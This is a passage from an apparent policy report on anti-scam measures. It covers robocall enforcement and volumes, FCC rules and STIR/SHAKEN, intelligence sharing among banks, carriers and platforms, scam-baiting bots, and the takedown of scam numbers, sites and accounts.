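The FTC has used tracebacks against the gateway providers that let foreign robocalls into the country. Under Project Point of No Entry, it sent enforcement letters citing recordings of calls that investigators had traced to the providers. In many of the calls, the caller pretended to be from Amazon, the Social Security Administration or a power company about to disconnect the customer.

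Prasad and colleagues compared 1,353 of these recordings, from 31 enforcement actions, with the calls in their honeypots. They report that about 99% of the targeted campaigns (sets of calls playing the same message) stopped after enforcement. The targeted campaigns made up 5.5% of the Observatory's calls that the researchers could group into campaigns. That is a substantial share for 31 actions, and other enforcement may have reached more.

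The action was slow. The Observatory had recorded 101 of the targeted campaigns. It recorded 96 of these before investigators traced a call from them, on average 387 days earlier. The letter came even later, so victims had been receiving calls for more than a year on average.

The 99% figure may overstate the drop. The Observatory recorded 1,925 groups of calls that matched the targeted recordings, and only eight matching groups were active in early 2024. But a campaign could be missing from those few months just because it didn't ring that honeypot. Comparing shares of calls is safer. Matching calls fell from 5.5% of grouped calls over the whole period to 0.5% in 2024, a drop of about nine-tenths. RRAPTOR, which receives more calls, found 94 matching groups in the same months, making up 1.4% of its grouped calls.

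Some of these campaigns would have ended without the letters, but the study has no comparison group to show how many. The traced calls date from December 2020 to October 2023, so a typical one came about 600 days before the 2024 check. If campaigns end at random and a traced campaign would otherwise have continued for another 387 days on average, about 79% would have ended by the check without a letter. If it would have continued for only 88 days on average, practically all of them would have. Eighty-eight days is the average life of the numbers that robocalls tell people to call, and more than half of those numbers lasted less than a day.

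Most of the targeted campaigns had been running for a long time, which makes the longer estimate more plausible. On that estimate, about a fifth of them would have continued without the letters, and the letters stopped nearly all of those. That is a real success, though a much smaller effect than 99%. The researchers could test this by checking their recordings to see how many untargeted campaigns of the same age also stopped.

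A campaign can also count as stopped while the gang behind it keeps calling, because by this definition a gang that records a new message starts a new campaign. Gangs can protect themselves by spreading their calls across carriers. The targeted campaigns used 1.6 carriers on average, but the hardest to stop, which threatened to cut off the victim's electricity within 30 minutes, used ten.

### Whether Americans get fewer robocalls

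Calls to the Observatory fell between 2019 and 2024, and Prasad and colleagues estimate that robocalls declined overall by 25% to 50%. They do not attribute the decline to any single cause. Complaints to the FTC barely fell over the same years, and Americans' reported fraud losses rose from 2022 to 2023. Some of the decline may also come from the honeypot itself. Callers who keep reaching a line that only says "Hello" have reason to remove it from their lists, so calls to an old honeypot could fall even if calls nationwide did not.

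More recent figures come from YouMail, a company that sells call protection and estimates monthly totals from its own call data. YouMail's *U.S. Consumers Received Just Over 3.8 Billion Robocalls in November 2025* (2025) puts the total for the first eleven months of 2025 at 48.4 billion, about the same as a year earlier. Volume peaked in April and then declined for seven months. It then rose, and by July 2026 was 15% above its low of October 2025. Even so, ConsumerAffairs' *US robocall volume reaches one year high in July* (2026) reports that the 48.7 billion calls in the year to July were the lowest twelve-month total since September 2022.

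These totals include pharmacy notices and payment reminders, which many people want, so the number of telemarketing and scam calls matters more. YouMail's estimates for four months come from ConsumerAffairs and two Telecompetitor reports, *Robocall research sees decline for 2024 despite October increase* (2024) and a later one (2026). Some of the amounts below are calculated from the daily rates and percentages in these sources.

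| Month | All robocalls | Telemarketing and scam calls | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | 4.9 billion | 2.4 billion | 48% |
| March 2026 | 4.2 billion | 2.3 billion | 55% |
| April 2026 | 4.2 billion | 2.5 billion | 60% |
| July 2026 | 4.35 billion | 2.1 billion | 49% |

Unwanted calls therefore made up a larger share of a smaller total by spring 2026, but that share fell back by July. October 2024 was an unusual month, and YouMail thinks the approaching elections raised the number of calls. The estimates show neither a lasting fall nor a lasting rise in telemarketing and scam calls since then.

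The long decline in the Observatory's honeypot and the flat recent totals from YouMail can both be right. The Observatory's decline began in 2019, whereas the YouMail comparison here starts in 2024. YouMail's totals also include billions of reminders meant for real customers, and the honeypot's lines receive few of these. Neither set of figures can show how much STIR/SHAKEN contributed, because carriers introduced it in the same years as new blocking software and more enforcement, and no group of American carriers was unaffected by all three to serve as a comparison.

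### The FCC's rules in 2025 and 2026

The FCC accepts most of the criticisms above and has responded with rules and proposals aimed at particular weaknesses.

| Weakness | FCC response | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| Internet phone companies obtain numbers directly and pass them to robocallers | Certifications about robocalls, public safety and national security | Adopted December 2025, extended November 2026 |
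| Other companies receive numbers indirectly, with less scrutiny | Certification for everyone who receives numbers | Proposed March 2026 |
| Carriers do not know who their customers are | Minimum identity details from new and renewing customers | Proposed April 2026 |
| Carriers accept calls from disreputable carriers | Set checks on every company that sends them calls | Proposed May 2026 |
| Carriers give A's on thin evidence | Written conditions for each level and a base fine of $1,000 a call | Proposed May 2026 |
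| Older links remove signatures | A ban on choosing such links when an internet route exists | Proposed May 2026 |
| Some internet calls arrive unsigned | Carriers must block them, except emergency calls and calls arriving directly from abroad | Proposed May 2026 |

The rules on numbers matter because scammers who rent a number can place calls that legitimately receive an A attestation. In its December announcement, the FCC (2025) extended existing certification duties to internet phone companies that already had direct access to numbers. The FCC (2026) then proposed covering every company that receives numbers, directly or indirectly. On 19 November 2026 it voted to bar several Chinese telecoms firms from direct access, citing both robocalls and espionage (Phillips (2026), in *Fed up with robocalls?*). The same month it added national security certifications for internet phone companies,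 according to Telecompaper's *FCC adopts new robocall rules; allows prisons to jam mobile phones*.

Blocking unsigned internet calls would be the biggest change. A missing signature currently has no automatic consequence, so a carrier with something to hide can leave it out. The FCC asks whether the rule would push such carriers to send all their calls over older links, where it would not apply. The proposed ban on choosing those links is meant to prevent this, but a carrier could avoid the ban by having no internet connections to neighbouring carriers. Neither proposal is likely to work fully until the older networks are gone.

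The proposal to identify customers has drawn the most opposition. Carriers would have to record at least a name, a physical address, a government-issued identification number and another phone number for each new or renewing customer. Bode (2026), in *shaken/stir*, reports that 16 groups have objected on privacy grounds, and argues that the plan would end anonymous prepaid phones and help government surveillance. The plan would also create a large store of identification numbers that criminals could steal, and a gang could still register with a stolen identity.

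The FCC's figures suggest it would be better to concentrate on phone companies than on their customers. The country has about 471 million retail phone connections, but only 10,872 phone companies are in the database where they must describe their measures against robocalls. Checking those companies thoroughly is a far smaller job than checking every customer, and it would reach the few carriers that seem to handle most illegal calls.

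### Whether other countries should copy the system

The main reason to copy STIR/SHAKEN is tracing. Investigators can use a call's signature to identify immediately which company accepted it, instead of going through a chain of requests. Carriers' blocking software can also use the signature as a further clue, and the TransNexus figures show that it has some value. A country that starts now could avoid several American mistakes by writing down the conditions for A-level attestation, vetting carriers before they get certificates and revoking the certificates of those that abuse them. This would be easier in a country with dozens of phone companies to supervise instead of thousands.

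A domestic signing system does little about the calls that worry Britain most, which come from abroad. A foreign carrier has no certificate in the system, so the gateway provider signs the call with a C, and the number may be genuine or forged. The border checks used by India, Finland and others address this directly by establishing whether the phone is really abroad, and they don't require every carrier in the country to replace its older equipment first.

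Countries could recognise one another's signatures, and American engineers have drafted a standard for this. The reliability of an A from abroad would then depend on how strictly the other country supervises its carriers, and American experience shows that such supervision can fail badly even under a single regulator. The FCC doubts whether it would have the legal power to punish misuse by foreign companies. It also asks whether the arrangement might make scam calls from abroad look officially approved.

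Signing becomes more useful once border checks push gangs to start their calls inside the country, as many already do in the United States. Data from a consultant to the American Bankers Association suggests that most illegal calls there start with a domestic phone company set up by the gang, which dials the victim before connecting the overseas call centre. A border check misses those calls, but a signature identifies the company that placed them. It therefore makes sense for a country like Britain to check foreign calls first and add signatures as its older networks close.

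## Sharing intelligence among carriers, banks, platforms and police

A carrier that detects a false caller number usually has no way to tell the bank whose customer is on the line, and a bank that finds a mule account has no routine way to tell the carrier which number the gang called from. Several countries have built feeds, exchanges and joint centres to close these gaps. Most publish how much they share and how many accounts they remove, but these figures don't show whether victims lose less money.

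### What companies can tell one another

The scam on Helen Marsh left four kinds of information that one company could have passed to another.

| What a company could share | In Helen's case | Who could use it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phone number | The +447 number her caller displayed | Other carriers, messaging apps | The gang may have forged it |
| Link | The address of the fake Northgate site | Carriers' text filters, web browsers, hosting companies | A new one costs the gang little |
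| Account details | The "safe account" | Any bank that sends money to it or holds it | They identify a person who may be innocent |
| Pattern of behaviour | A large payment to a new payee during a long call | Any bank | Some honest payments look the same |

A company can search its records for a shared number, link or account, but the information is out of date once the gang switches to another. A pattern of behaviour stays useful for longer, though each company has to turn it into a rule that its own systems can apply. In Britain, gangs were adding stolen card details to the wallet apps on their own phones. Phone and finance specialists wrote an alert explaining the method so that banks could look for it, according to the National Economic Crime Centre's *NECC Annual Report 2025-2026*.

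Information that one company has finished with can still be useful to another. A gang can use a SIM card once, to receive the code that opens a messaging account, and the account often keeps working after the carrier cuts off the SIM. After officials on the Thai border seized a box of British SIM cards bound for scam compounds, the carriers shared the numbers through Stop Scams UK, a membership body for phone, finance and technology companies. Members could then look for accounts opened with those numbers.

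### Takedown companies that kept their lists to themselves

Some of the clearest evidence of the harm done by not sharing intelligence is from 2008, when banks were hiring specialist companies to get phishing sites, which imitate a bank to collect passwords, taken offline. The companies estimated that they did this within a few hours, but Tyler Moore and Richard Clayton, security researchers at Harvard and Cambridge, measured an average of a few days.

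They explained the difference on Light Blue Touchpaper (2008), a blog by Cambridge security researchers. They had lists of phishing sites from several sources, including two takedown companies. The lists covered six months, according to the paper's abstract (reprinted by CircleID, 2008). Company A often knew about a site that imitated one of company B's clients, but it gave the address to the researchers and not to B, so B did nothing. Moore later said that the company with the contract did not know about more than a third of the pages imitating its client banks (Harvard Magazine's *Tyler Moore explains how the bad guys take over personal computers*).

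Sites that the contracted company never learned about stayed up about five days longer, and those it learned about late stayed up about two days longer. Moore and Clayton used what they called a "rough and ready" model to estimate that the lack of sharing put an extra $326 million a year at risk. The estimate may be too high for the sites it covers, because a site that nobody reported to the contracted company may also have had few visitors. But it covers only two companies' lists, and several other companies were in the business.

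Moore and Clayton proposed that takedown companies give competitors their raw lists of sites, as antivirus companies had done with suspicious code since the early 1990s. Eric Olsen of Cyveillance, a takedown company, replied that companies invest in finding sites because a better list wins customers, and that some would leave the business if they had to give the list away. Moore accepted that companies might rely on one another's work, but cited research on other areas of security suggesting that the problem would not be that severe. He and Clayton thought the banks could settle the matter, since they paid the takedown companies and stood to gain most.

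Saving two days would matter less against today's text scams, since most people who visit a fake site do so within minutes of receiving the text. A late warning could still protect people from a fake investment platform, which a victim may use for months.

In *Helping Hands* (2022), Bouwman, Le Pochat and colleagues found less encouraging results for sharing when they followed the COVID-19 Cyber Threat Coalition, a group of over 4,000 volunteers who pooled reports of malicious websites during the pandemic. The coalition's blocklist mostly repeated what commercial sources already had. Members' own discoveries often failed its quality check, which depended on whether existing security products had flagged the site. The check kept errors low, but it also tended to remove the sites that nobody else had found.

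Existing detection systems had already flagged 58% of the sites when the coalition listed them. They had flagged only 25% of the sites with a pandemic theme, which made up less than 4% of the list. Sharing was therefore most likely to add something new on the pandemic, the narrow subject the group had formed to deal with. These results also suggest that an exchange is better judged by how much of what members receive is new to them than by its size.

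### From a private feed to a common exchange

In the simplest arrangement, one organisation passes information to another. Britain's tax authority, HMRC, gave phone companies the numbers that fraudsters were using for fake tax rebates, and the companies blocked them. According to Deloitte, a consultancy, reports of tax rebate scams fell 97% in the year to December 2021. Deloitte takes this as clear proof that such collaboration works. The fall is large enough that blocking probably contributed, but it is a fall in reports, not losses, and fraudsters can switch to posing as other organisations, such as parcel companies.

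Private feeds become unmanageable as more organisations join. Fifty organisations that all share with one another need 1,225 separate agreements, or 50 if they use a common exchange.

The Global Signal Exchange is the largest attempt to share intelligence about scams. It is a British non-profit owned by Oxford Information Labs, and it opened in January 2025 with Google as a co-founder. Its members, which include technology companies, banks and public bodies, send in "signals", mostly web, IP and email addresses. According to Google Cloud, the exchange grew from 40 million web addresses and domains at launch to over a billion signals from more than 50 feeds. By July 2026 the total was 1.3 billion, according to Cifas (2026), a British fraud-prevention body with nearly 800 members. Cifas contributed almost 500 new signals on its first day.

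The total is a poor measure of how useful the exchange is. Scam sites tend to be short-lived, so many of the addresses must be out of date, and the feeds may overlap as much as the coalition's sources did. The exchange could also get signals to members faster. SecurityBrief Asia reported that the exchange was still finishing tests of a feed that sends members each signal as soon as it arrives.

The best evidence for the exchange is a case in which the National Crime Agency shared 87 email addresses and four web addresses, and Google used them to find a criminal network's Gmail accounts. This led to action against nearly 50,000 accounts and more than 5,000 fake websites, according to New Business' *How 87 email addresses became 50,000 disruptions* (2026).

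Most of what the exchange's founders call a multiplier effect must have come from Google's own search, since Google can see how its accounts connect. An ordinary email from the agency to Google could have started the same search. The case is good evidence that police should tell platforms what they know, but weaker evidence that they need an exchange to do it.

Australia's largest banks set up the Australian Financial Crimes Exchange, a non-profit company, in 2016, and phone companies have since joined. Members share scam phone numbers, links and account details in near real time. In 2024 the exchange began sending reports to Meta through Meta's Fraud Intelligence Reciprocal Exchange, which the Aspen Institute's *Scaling Scam Prevention Through Shared Intelligence* describes as a two-way feed between Meta and banks, retailers and phone companies. Meta said the first 102 reports led it to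 remove about 9,000 scam pages and 8,000 faked celebrity advertisements, or about 170 items per report.

Banks usually get their information from people who have already paid the scammer, so it comes too late to prevent the first victim's payment. It is still useful for finding the advertisement that drew that victim in, which other people may be seeing.

### Teams with an end date

A fusion cell brings several sectors together for a fixed time to work on one type of scam. The National Anti-Scam Centre, which Australia's consumer regulator runs, held its third fusion cell, on romance scams, from July to December 2025. It involved dating apps, social media companies, banks, cryptocurrency exchanges, police, academics, victim support groups and survivors of these scams.

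The cell referred 377 websites, messaging accounts, emails and social media profiles for takedown or blocking, or about two a day. It also referred 1,004 suspicious transactions and 168 cryptocurrency wallet addresses for investigation or blocking. These counts do not measure how many accounts the companies closed or how much loss the referrals prevented. People who reported romance scams to Scamwatch lost A$28.6 million in 2025, but the cell has not estimated how much higher that figure would have been without its work.

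Some of the cell's work could outlast it. Banks and cryptocurrency exchanges agreed on a way to tell each other about suspected scam payments, which matters because a bank loses sight of money once it is converted into cryptocurrency. The cell also tested having banks refer customers who were still in contact with a scammer to support groups. The test produced few referrals, and the centre says it learned mainly about the practical difficulties. A temporary team of people from different companies seems well suited to designing and testing such connections, but running them afterwards needs permanent staff.

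Police have also held much shorter joint actions. In May 2026 American investigators met companies including Apple, Google, Meta and Coinbase in Washington for four days and gave them information on scam centres in Southeast Asia. The companies then acted voluntarily against more than 1.4 million social media and email accounts, according to the IRS's *Scam Center Strike Force announces results of U.S. & private industry ‘Disruption Week’* (2026), and Thai police arrested seven people. A similar event in London in October focused on gangs in Africa. The National Crime Agency's *NCA hosts international law enforcement and tech industry crackdown on fraud* reports almost 30 arrests and the removal of 3.7 million profiles and accounts.

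The London event removed more than 120,000 accounts for every arrest, which suggests that accounts are cheap for the gangs. Platforms also remove fake accounts in bulk throughout the year, and the totals don't show how many of the accounts removed in the event would have been removed anyway. The companies could find out by checking how many of them their own systems had flagged before the police shared anything.

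### Standing centres

Singapore's police opened an Anti-Scam Centre in 2019, and staff from several banks now work alongside its officers. An officer who learns where a victim sent money can ask a bank employee in the same office to trace it, instead of writing to the bank and waiting. The police can already freeze accounts, so the centre mainly saves time. It also uses software to text people whose payments suggest that a scammer is still deceiving them.

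Singapore's police publish the money they recover and an estimate of the losses they avert. The estimate depends on what each victim would have gone on to pay, which nobody can observe. Still, the estimate is closer to measuring the harm prevented than a count of removed accounts is.

The FBI's Operation Level Up does similar work for victims of cryptocurrency investment scams. Agents contact people who appear to be paying into a fake platform, and the bureau says about three-quarters of them had not realised it was a scam. Agents cannot reach everyone at once, so the FBI could measure the effect of these calls fairly well by making them in random order and comparing what the first group paid over the following week with what people still waiting paid. This would not deny anybody a warning that the FBI had the staff to give.

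Britain's Online Crime Centre has more members but fewer results so far. The government committed £31 million to it, and it was due to start in April 2026. The Home Office and the National Crime Agency lead it, with the City of London Police. Its members are to combine data on phone numbers, websites and emails with information on how criminals behave, then block calls, freeze accounts and remove sites. Dan Jarvis, the security minister, said that the centre would "draw on existing enforcement powers" (Jarvis (2026), in *Internet*). It therefore has to rely on what its members could already do separately.

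The alert on phone wallets came out of work through the new centre. The National Economic Crime Centre also mentions data-sharing pilots but gives no figures for their results. It expects the new centre to be fully operational only in 2027-28. An older British scheme, Data Fusion, combines data from eight banks with police data. Between July 2025 and the spring of 2026 it sent more than 100 pieces of intelligence to law enforcement and more than 50 to banks, but these counts don't show what effect the intelligence had. The government says it will judge its whole fraud strategy by agreed measures, including how common fraud is on online platforms, and by targeted evaluations. That would be more informative than the National Economic Crime Centre's count of 5,500 fraud "disruptions" in 2025-26, in which an arrest and a successful education campaign can each count as one.

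The American equivalent, the Threat Disruption Center, opened in November 2026. It belongs to the Homeland Security Task Force, a network of more than 30 federal agencies and over 440 state and local partners. The centre's staff sort victims' complaints, trace the money and pass what they find to companies. TRM Labs, the contractor that built the centre's investigation software, reported the first results. *DOJ, DHS partner on new unit tackling scams and cybercrime* (Greig, 2026) gives the company's count of over 1,600 scam websites that the centre has tried to have removed, over 6,600 wallet addresses now in a screening network, and 101 fraud networks previously unknown to investigators.

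A screening network can trigger action at the moment money moves, which a list of websites cannot do. TRM Labs runs one called Beacon. When an investigator flags a wallet, the software also labels wallets connected to it, and a participating cryptocurrency exchange gets an alert when money from any of them arrives. The exchange can then hold the deposit before the gang withdraws it. Like Truecaller's linking of phone numbers, this method can make wrong connections, which here can hold up an innocent person's money.

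All these figures measure activity, and the company that supplied them benefits if they look good. The government is paying TRM about $95 million for one year under a contract it awarded without competitive bidding, according to Claims Journal's *Trump Administration Unveils Project to Combat Cybercrime* (2026). A competitor, Chainalysis, sued over the award, and the case was dismissed in September. To cover the contract, the centre would need to prevent only one dollar in every 220 of the losses that victims reported to the FBI in 2025, but the total of 1,600 websites doesn't show whether it has done so.

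The table compares these bodies, leaving out the private feeds.

| Body | Legal basis | Speed | What its published figures count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global Signal Exchange | Voluntary membership; companies act under their own terms of service | Instant feed still in testing | Signals held; accounts and sites removed |
| Australian Financial Crimes Exchange | Voluntary membership | Near real time between members | Reports passed on; items Meta removed |
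| Romance-scam fusion cell | Voluntary participation | Six months of joint work | Referrals |
| Singapore's Anti-Scam Centre | Police powers | Bank staff in the same office | Money recovered; estimated losses averted |
| UK Online Crime Centre | Members' existing powers | Aims to share data instantly | No totals in its first annual account |
| US Threat Disruption Center | Executive order of March 2026; companies' terms of service; court orders for seizures | Aims for near real time | Sites targeted, wallets listed, networks identified |

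### What the law allows

Under Britain's Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023, if the mule's bank closes his account and he applies to another, his old bank can warn the new one without risking a lawsuit for breach of confidence. Helen's phone company has no equivalent protection if it tells Northgate about a long call from an unverified number, although Northgate could use that fact while the money is still in her account. The Home Office's *Economic crime information sharing* (2026), a call for evidence, acknowledges that the protection covers firms under money-laundering rules but not phone companies, online platforms or marketplaces.

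Banks needed this protection because English courts have long required them to keep customers' affairs confidential. A 1924 judgment allows four exceptions: legal compulsion, a public duty, the bank's own interests and the customer's consent. A bank that wrongly relied on an exception could face a claim.

Data-protection law is a separate obstacle, which the 2023 Act does not remove. Companies need a lawful reason to share personal data, and the sharing must be necessary and proportionate. Preventing crime can be a lawful reason, as a 2025 Act made more explicit. The Home Office concludes that sharing is technically possible in most circumstances but companies hold back in practice. Jarvis blames a lack of confidence caused by the threat of legal challenge (Jarvis (2026), in *Economic Crime Information Sharing*).

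The banks' experience suggests that clearer guidance on the law won't be enough to get companies to share intelligence. Banks have had explicit protection under the 2023 Act, and the Home Office has been told that direct sharing is growing, but few firms use the power to share through an intermediary, which is how a common exchange works. An earlier law let banks file joint reports of suspected money laundering, but few did, mainly because they first had to notify the National Crime Agency. Extending the 2023 Act to phone companies and platforms would remove a real risk, but somebody would still have to build a system that makes sharing easy.

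Until then, British companies can pass information through the National Crime Agency, which has had the legal power to receive and disclose it since 2013. Data Fusion relies on this power. Going through an agency is good enough for mapping a gang's accounts over several months, but the process would have to be automatic to help someone who is on the phone with a scammer.

American law has a similar gap. Section 314(b) of the USA PATRIOT Act protects banks that warn one another about suspected money laundering, but it does not cover phone companies. Australia goes further in protecting companies that act on shared information. Its Scams Prevention Framework of 2025 shields a company from civil claims if it blocks a suspected scam in good faith for up to 28 days while it investigates. The action must be proportionate, and the company must promptly reverse it if the suspicion proves wrong. The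 time limit matters because a company otherwise has little reason to reopen a case when only the blocked customer is losing anything.

A person whom one bank wrongly marks as a money mule can go to another bank, but if every bank receives the mark, they may be unable to open an account anywhere. Sharing can also make an error look confirmed, as when bank B copies bank A's flag on a customer and A later takes B's flag as independent evidence. An exchange can prevent this by recording who first supplied each item and why, and by making members withdraw items they find to be wrong.

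Companies sometimes try to protect privacy by sharing hashes, which are scrambled codes calculated from account numbers that cannot be directly reversed. Two banks can then compare codes without showing each other their customers. But a British sort code and account number together have only 14 digits, so a computer that calculates ten billion hashes a second could try every combination, at most 100 trillion, in under three hours and recover every account number on the list. Banks need a secret key or a more elaborate matching method to keep the numbers private.

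Competition law also limits what rivals can arrange together. If banks agreed to refuse the same customers, or carriers agreed to cut off the same small provider, the target could call it a boycott. It is safer to share the evidence and let each member decide, as the American centre does. *US enlists private firms to cut scammers off from victims’ cash* (Markovic, 2026) quotes the task force as saying that companies can act "independently under their terms of service", while the government handles prosecutions and court-authorised seizures.

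The data is often hard to combine. One company may use "scam" for any unwanted call, while another uses it only for a payment that a customer has disputed. Some companies label an account a mule on suspicion, while others wait for proof. ACAMS, an association of financial crime specialists, notes that many institutions run systems with hundreds of data fields. Without a common format, companies must arrange each connection separately, which favours large firms. According to evidence reviewed by the consumer group Which?, Britain's voluntary data-sharing schemes are fragmented and fairly small.

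Which? wants the government to make participation compulsory. This would partly answer Olsen's 2008 objection, because no company could take from the exchange without contributing. But compulsion can also lower the quality of reports, as the money-laundering rules show. British firms commit an offence if they fail to report a suspicion, so they have reason to report whenever they are in doubt, and they filed 866,616 reports in the 2025 reporting year. A duty to share scam data should therefore cover only items that a company has confirmed and acted on, such as a number it has disconnected.

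Information about people is the hardest to share across borders. Web addresses are easy to share because they reveal little about anybody, but evidence for an arrest has to pass through several countries' police and courts. In one case, Microsoft gave the National Crime Agency intelligence about an Indian call centre whose staff posed as Microsoft employees. British officials matched it with more than 100 victims' reports and worked with the FBI and Indian investigators. The investigation took 18 months and led to two arrests.

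### Bots that keep scammers talking

Victims' reports reveal a mule account only after somebody has paid into it. A scam-baiting bot poses as a victim to find the account earlier. It answers the scammer's messages or calls, appears willing to pay and asks where to send the money. The bot's operator can give the account details to the bank that holds the account, and give other companies the scammer's phone numbers and links. The British government plans to have police use such bots (*New disruption unit launched in crackdown on fraud* (2026)).

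In *Send to which account?*, Siadati, Jafarian and Jafarikhah (2025) tested a language-model system on real scammers. It started more than 2,600 conversations over five months, and just under half the scammers answered its first message. It obtained sensitive details, such as mule accounts, at a reported rate of about 32%. Human operators reviewed the model's proposed replies and accepted about 70% of them. The test shows that some scammers will give account details to such a system, but it did not measure how much money banks saved by acting on them.

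A bank should also check these details before it freezes an account, because a scammer who suspects a bot can give it the account number of a rival or a stranger. The bank can look for the usual signs of a mule account. If the account is new and has received nothing, the bank can watch it and stop the first suspicious payment.

Some bots are meant only to waste scammers' time. In November 2024 O2 introduced Daisy, an AI voice that plays a chatty grandmother, and said the bot had kept some fraudsters on the line for 40 minutes. At the prices Figueiredo and colleagues measured in 2024, a call of that length would cost about $8.50 to run. If a worker in a scam compound costs the gang $2 an hour, as assumed earlier, the call would waste only $1.33 of labour.

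The larger benefit comes from the calls the scammer had no time to make. At twelve conversations an hour, a scammer could have eight in 40 minutes. If one in 200 leads to a payment, the bot prevents 0.04 successful scams on average. That saves $6 if each victim would lose $150, which is less than the bot costs, but £376 if each would lose £9,400, as Helen did. Time-wasting bots are therefore worth using against gangs that take large sums, provided that the gangs' calls reach the bot. A caller as selective as Helen's would rarely ring a bot, just as they would rarely ring a honeypot.

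## Removing scam numbers, websites and accounts

A scam-baiting bot can collect a gang's links and phone numbers, and an exchange can pass them on, but only the company that provides a website, number or account can remove it. Helen Marsh's mobile operator can block the link to the fake Northgate site only for its own customers, while the hosting company can protect everyone who has not yet visited the site by deleting it. It is hard to find the hosting company and persuade it to act while the site is still earning money.

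### From a report to a removal

Taking down Helen's fake bank site involves six steps, and someone can hold up each of them.

| Step | What happens | Who can refuse or stall |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | A customer, a security firm or the bank notices the site | Whoever receives the report, by ignoring it |
| Evidence | The bank saves the address, the time and a copy of the page | The gang, by hiding the page from investigators |
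| Finding the provider | The bank looks up which registrar sold the web name and which company hosts the page | A reseller that will not name its customer |
| Request or order | The bank asks either company to apply its terms of service, or goes to court | The registrar or host, if it doubts the evidence or is out of the court's reach; the judge |
| Removal | The registrar suspends the name or the host deletes the page | A host that waits for its customer's side of the story |
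| Check for return | The bank searches for the same page at a new address | A provider that treats the new address as a new case |

Many fake sites come from phishing kits, ready-made software that developers sell or rent to gangs. Some kits make evidence hard to collect. *Outsider Phishing Kit Survives Takedown With 700 New Pages* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the Outsider kit can detect security firms' automated visitors. Another kit, YY Lai Yu, makes visitors click through a "human verification" screen before the fake page appears, according to Google Threat Intelligence Group's *2 PhaaS 2 Furious* (2026). However, Outsider's pages follow a fixed file-naming scheme, so investigators who have found one page can search for others. This works less well against Darcula, which uses AI to copy a company's real website and makes every page different.

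Before cancelling a phone number, the investigator must show that the gang controls it, because cancelling a forged number hurts only its real owner. Numbers that a recorded message tells people to call back are better targets because the gang has to be able to answer them. Honeypots that keep callers talking collect more of these callback numbers. In the first five months of 2024, Prasad and colleagues found 2,325 of them in calls to RRAPTOR, a honeypot that does this, and 247 in calls to the Robocall Observatory, which does not. RRAPTOR also received almost three times as many calls, so it found roughly three times as many numbers per call.

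If the provider of a callback number won't cancel it, a carrier can still stop its own customers from calling that number. In 2025, Australia's National Anti-Scam Centre sent the carrier Optus hundreds of callback numbers to block.

Compliance with most takedown requests is voluntary. The provider checks the site or account against its own rules and may leave up an obvious scam that they don't cover. Singapore's police gave Meta 146 examples of scams aimed at the country's users, and Meta's staff found that only 23% broke its policies. The rest, including fake concert tickets and job advertisements from impostors, broke "the spirit of the policy, but not the letter". Reuters reported this from internal documents it obtained, in articles reprinted on the Pulitzer Prizes' page *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters*.

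A provider is less able to refuse a takedown request backed by a court order. SecurityWeek's *Google Says Chinese ‘Lighthouse’ Phishing Kit Disrupted Following Lawsuit* explains that a company can sue criminals it cannot name, get an order to seize their domain names, and demand that hosting companies and registrars hand over records that may identify them. A foreign host may ignore an American order unless it has business in the United States to protect.

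### How long scam numbers, sites and accounts last

The callback numbers that the Robocall Observatory recorded lasted 88 days on average, although more than half lasted less than a day. The 481 of 6,010 numbers that lasted more than a year account for at least a third of that average. Many of these long-lived numbers belonged to pharmacies, schools and legal telemarketers, so a typical scam number probably lasts far less than 88 days. However, the honeypot recorded a number only when a caller mentioned it, so a number recorded only once could have worked for weeks. The data also don't show whether a phone company removed a number or the gang dropped it.

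Most recent figures for websites count how many exist rather than how long each one lasts. Silent Push's *Smishing Triad*, a security firm's report on a Chinese group that specialises in scam texts, found that the group changed its domain names frequently and had about 25,000 of them online in any eight-day period. Whalebone, another security firm, found a campaign against American phone customers that registered new domain names in batches every day. Moore and Clayton's average lifetime of a few days dates from 2008, long before these campaigns.

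The reported size of a takedown also depends on what people count. Security Boulevard's *Google Sues Chinese Threat Group Using Gemini AI in Phishing Scams* (2026) attributes 9,000 fake websites to the Outsider kit. The security firm Group-IB linked the kit to over 10,000 domains (registered web names) and 100,000 pages. Google counted more than 1.59 million web addresses in five months, according to its court complaint, quoted in Baird Holm's *Google Joins the Fight Against Fraud*. Counting addresses instead of sites therefore makes the total for the same kit over 150 times larger.

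Australia's totals also leave out the time from detection to removal, so they can't show whether most victims had already visited the sites. In 2025 the National Anti-Scam Centre sent over 8,400 websites for assessment, which led to the removal of more than 7,500 scam addresses. In the first quarter of 2026 it reported the removal of 5,834 websites, about three times the previous year's quarterly average. A third of them were fake gambling sites, and even without those the number was double that average. The centre may have become better at finding sites, or there may have been more to find.

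For Facebook, the centre mostly counts what it sent, not what came down. It referred over 7,000 suspected scam addresses to Meta in 2025.

Scam accounts can stay up for a long time even when many people report them. Reuters reports that a hacker took over a Canadian air force recruiter's Facebook account in October 2024 and used it to promote a cryptocurrency scheme. She estimates that Meta received more than 100 reports about the account. After about a month, a former colleague told her that he had lost C$40,000, and at least four other colleagues had lost money by the time Meta removed the account. Reuters also checked five advertisers that a Meta employee had listed internally among the "scammiest" on the platform. Two were still active more than six months later.

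Journalists chose these cases because they were bad, so the cases don't show a typical lifetime. But Meta's own staff estimated in 2023 that Facebook and Instagram users filed about 100,000 valid reports a week about fraudsters messaging them, and that the company ignored or wrongly rejected 96% of those reports. It aimed to cut that share to 75%.

### When removal makes a scam unprofitable

A gang has reason to keep replacing numbers, sites and accounts as long as each one earns more than it costs. The break-even removal time, T*, is how long one must stay live before it has earned back its cost:

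T* = c / e

Suppose a replacement phone number costs a scam gang $20 and earns $10 an hour. It breaks even after two hours. If the phone company cancels it after 24 hours, the gang has taken in $240, a profit of $220.

Removing linked numbers together can change this result. The table uses the same invented costs and a ring of 26 numbers, the typical size that Truecaller reports.

| Numbers removed together | Numbers in use | Cost of replacing them | Earnings per hour | Break-even time |
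|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | $20 | $10 | 2 hours |
| 26 | 1 | $520 | $10 | 52 hours |
| 26 | 5 | $520 | $50 | 10.4 hours |
| 26 | 26 | $520 | $260 | 2 hours |

Removing a whole ring helps only if many of its numbers are idle, because a ring that uses every number at once loses nothing extra. Phone companies also have less reason to cancel idle numbers, because nobody has complained about them and the only evidence is that they resemble or connect to a scam number.

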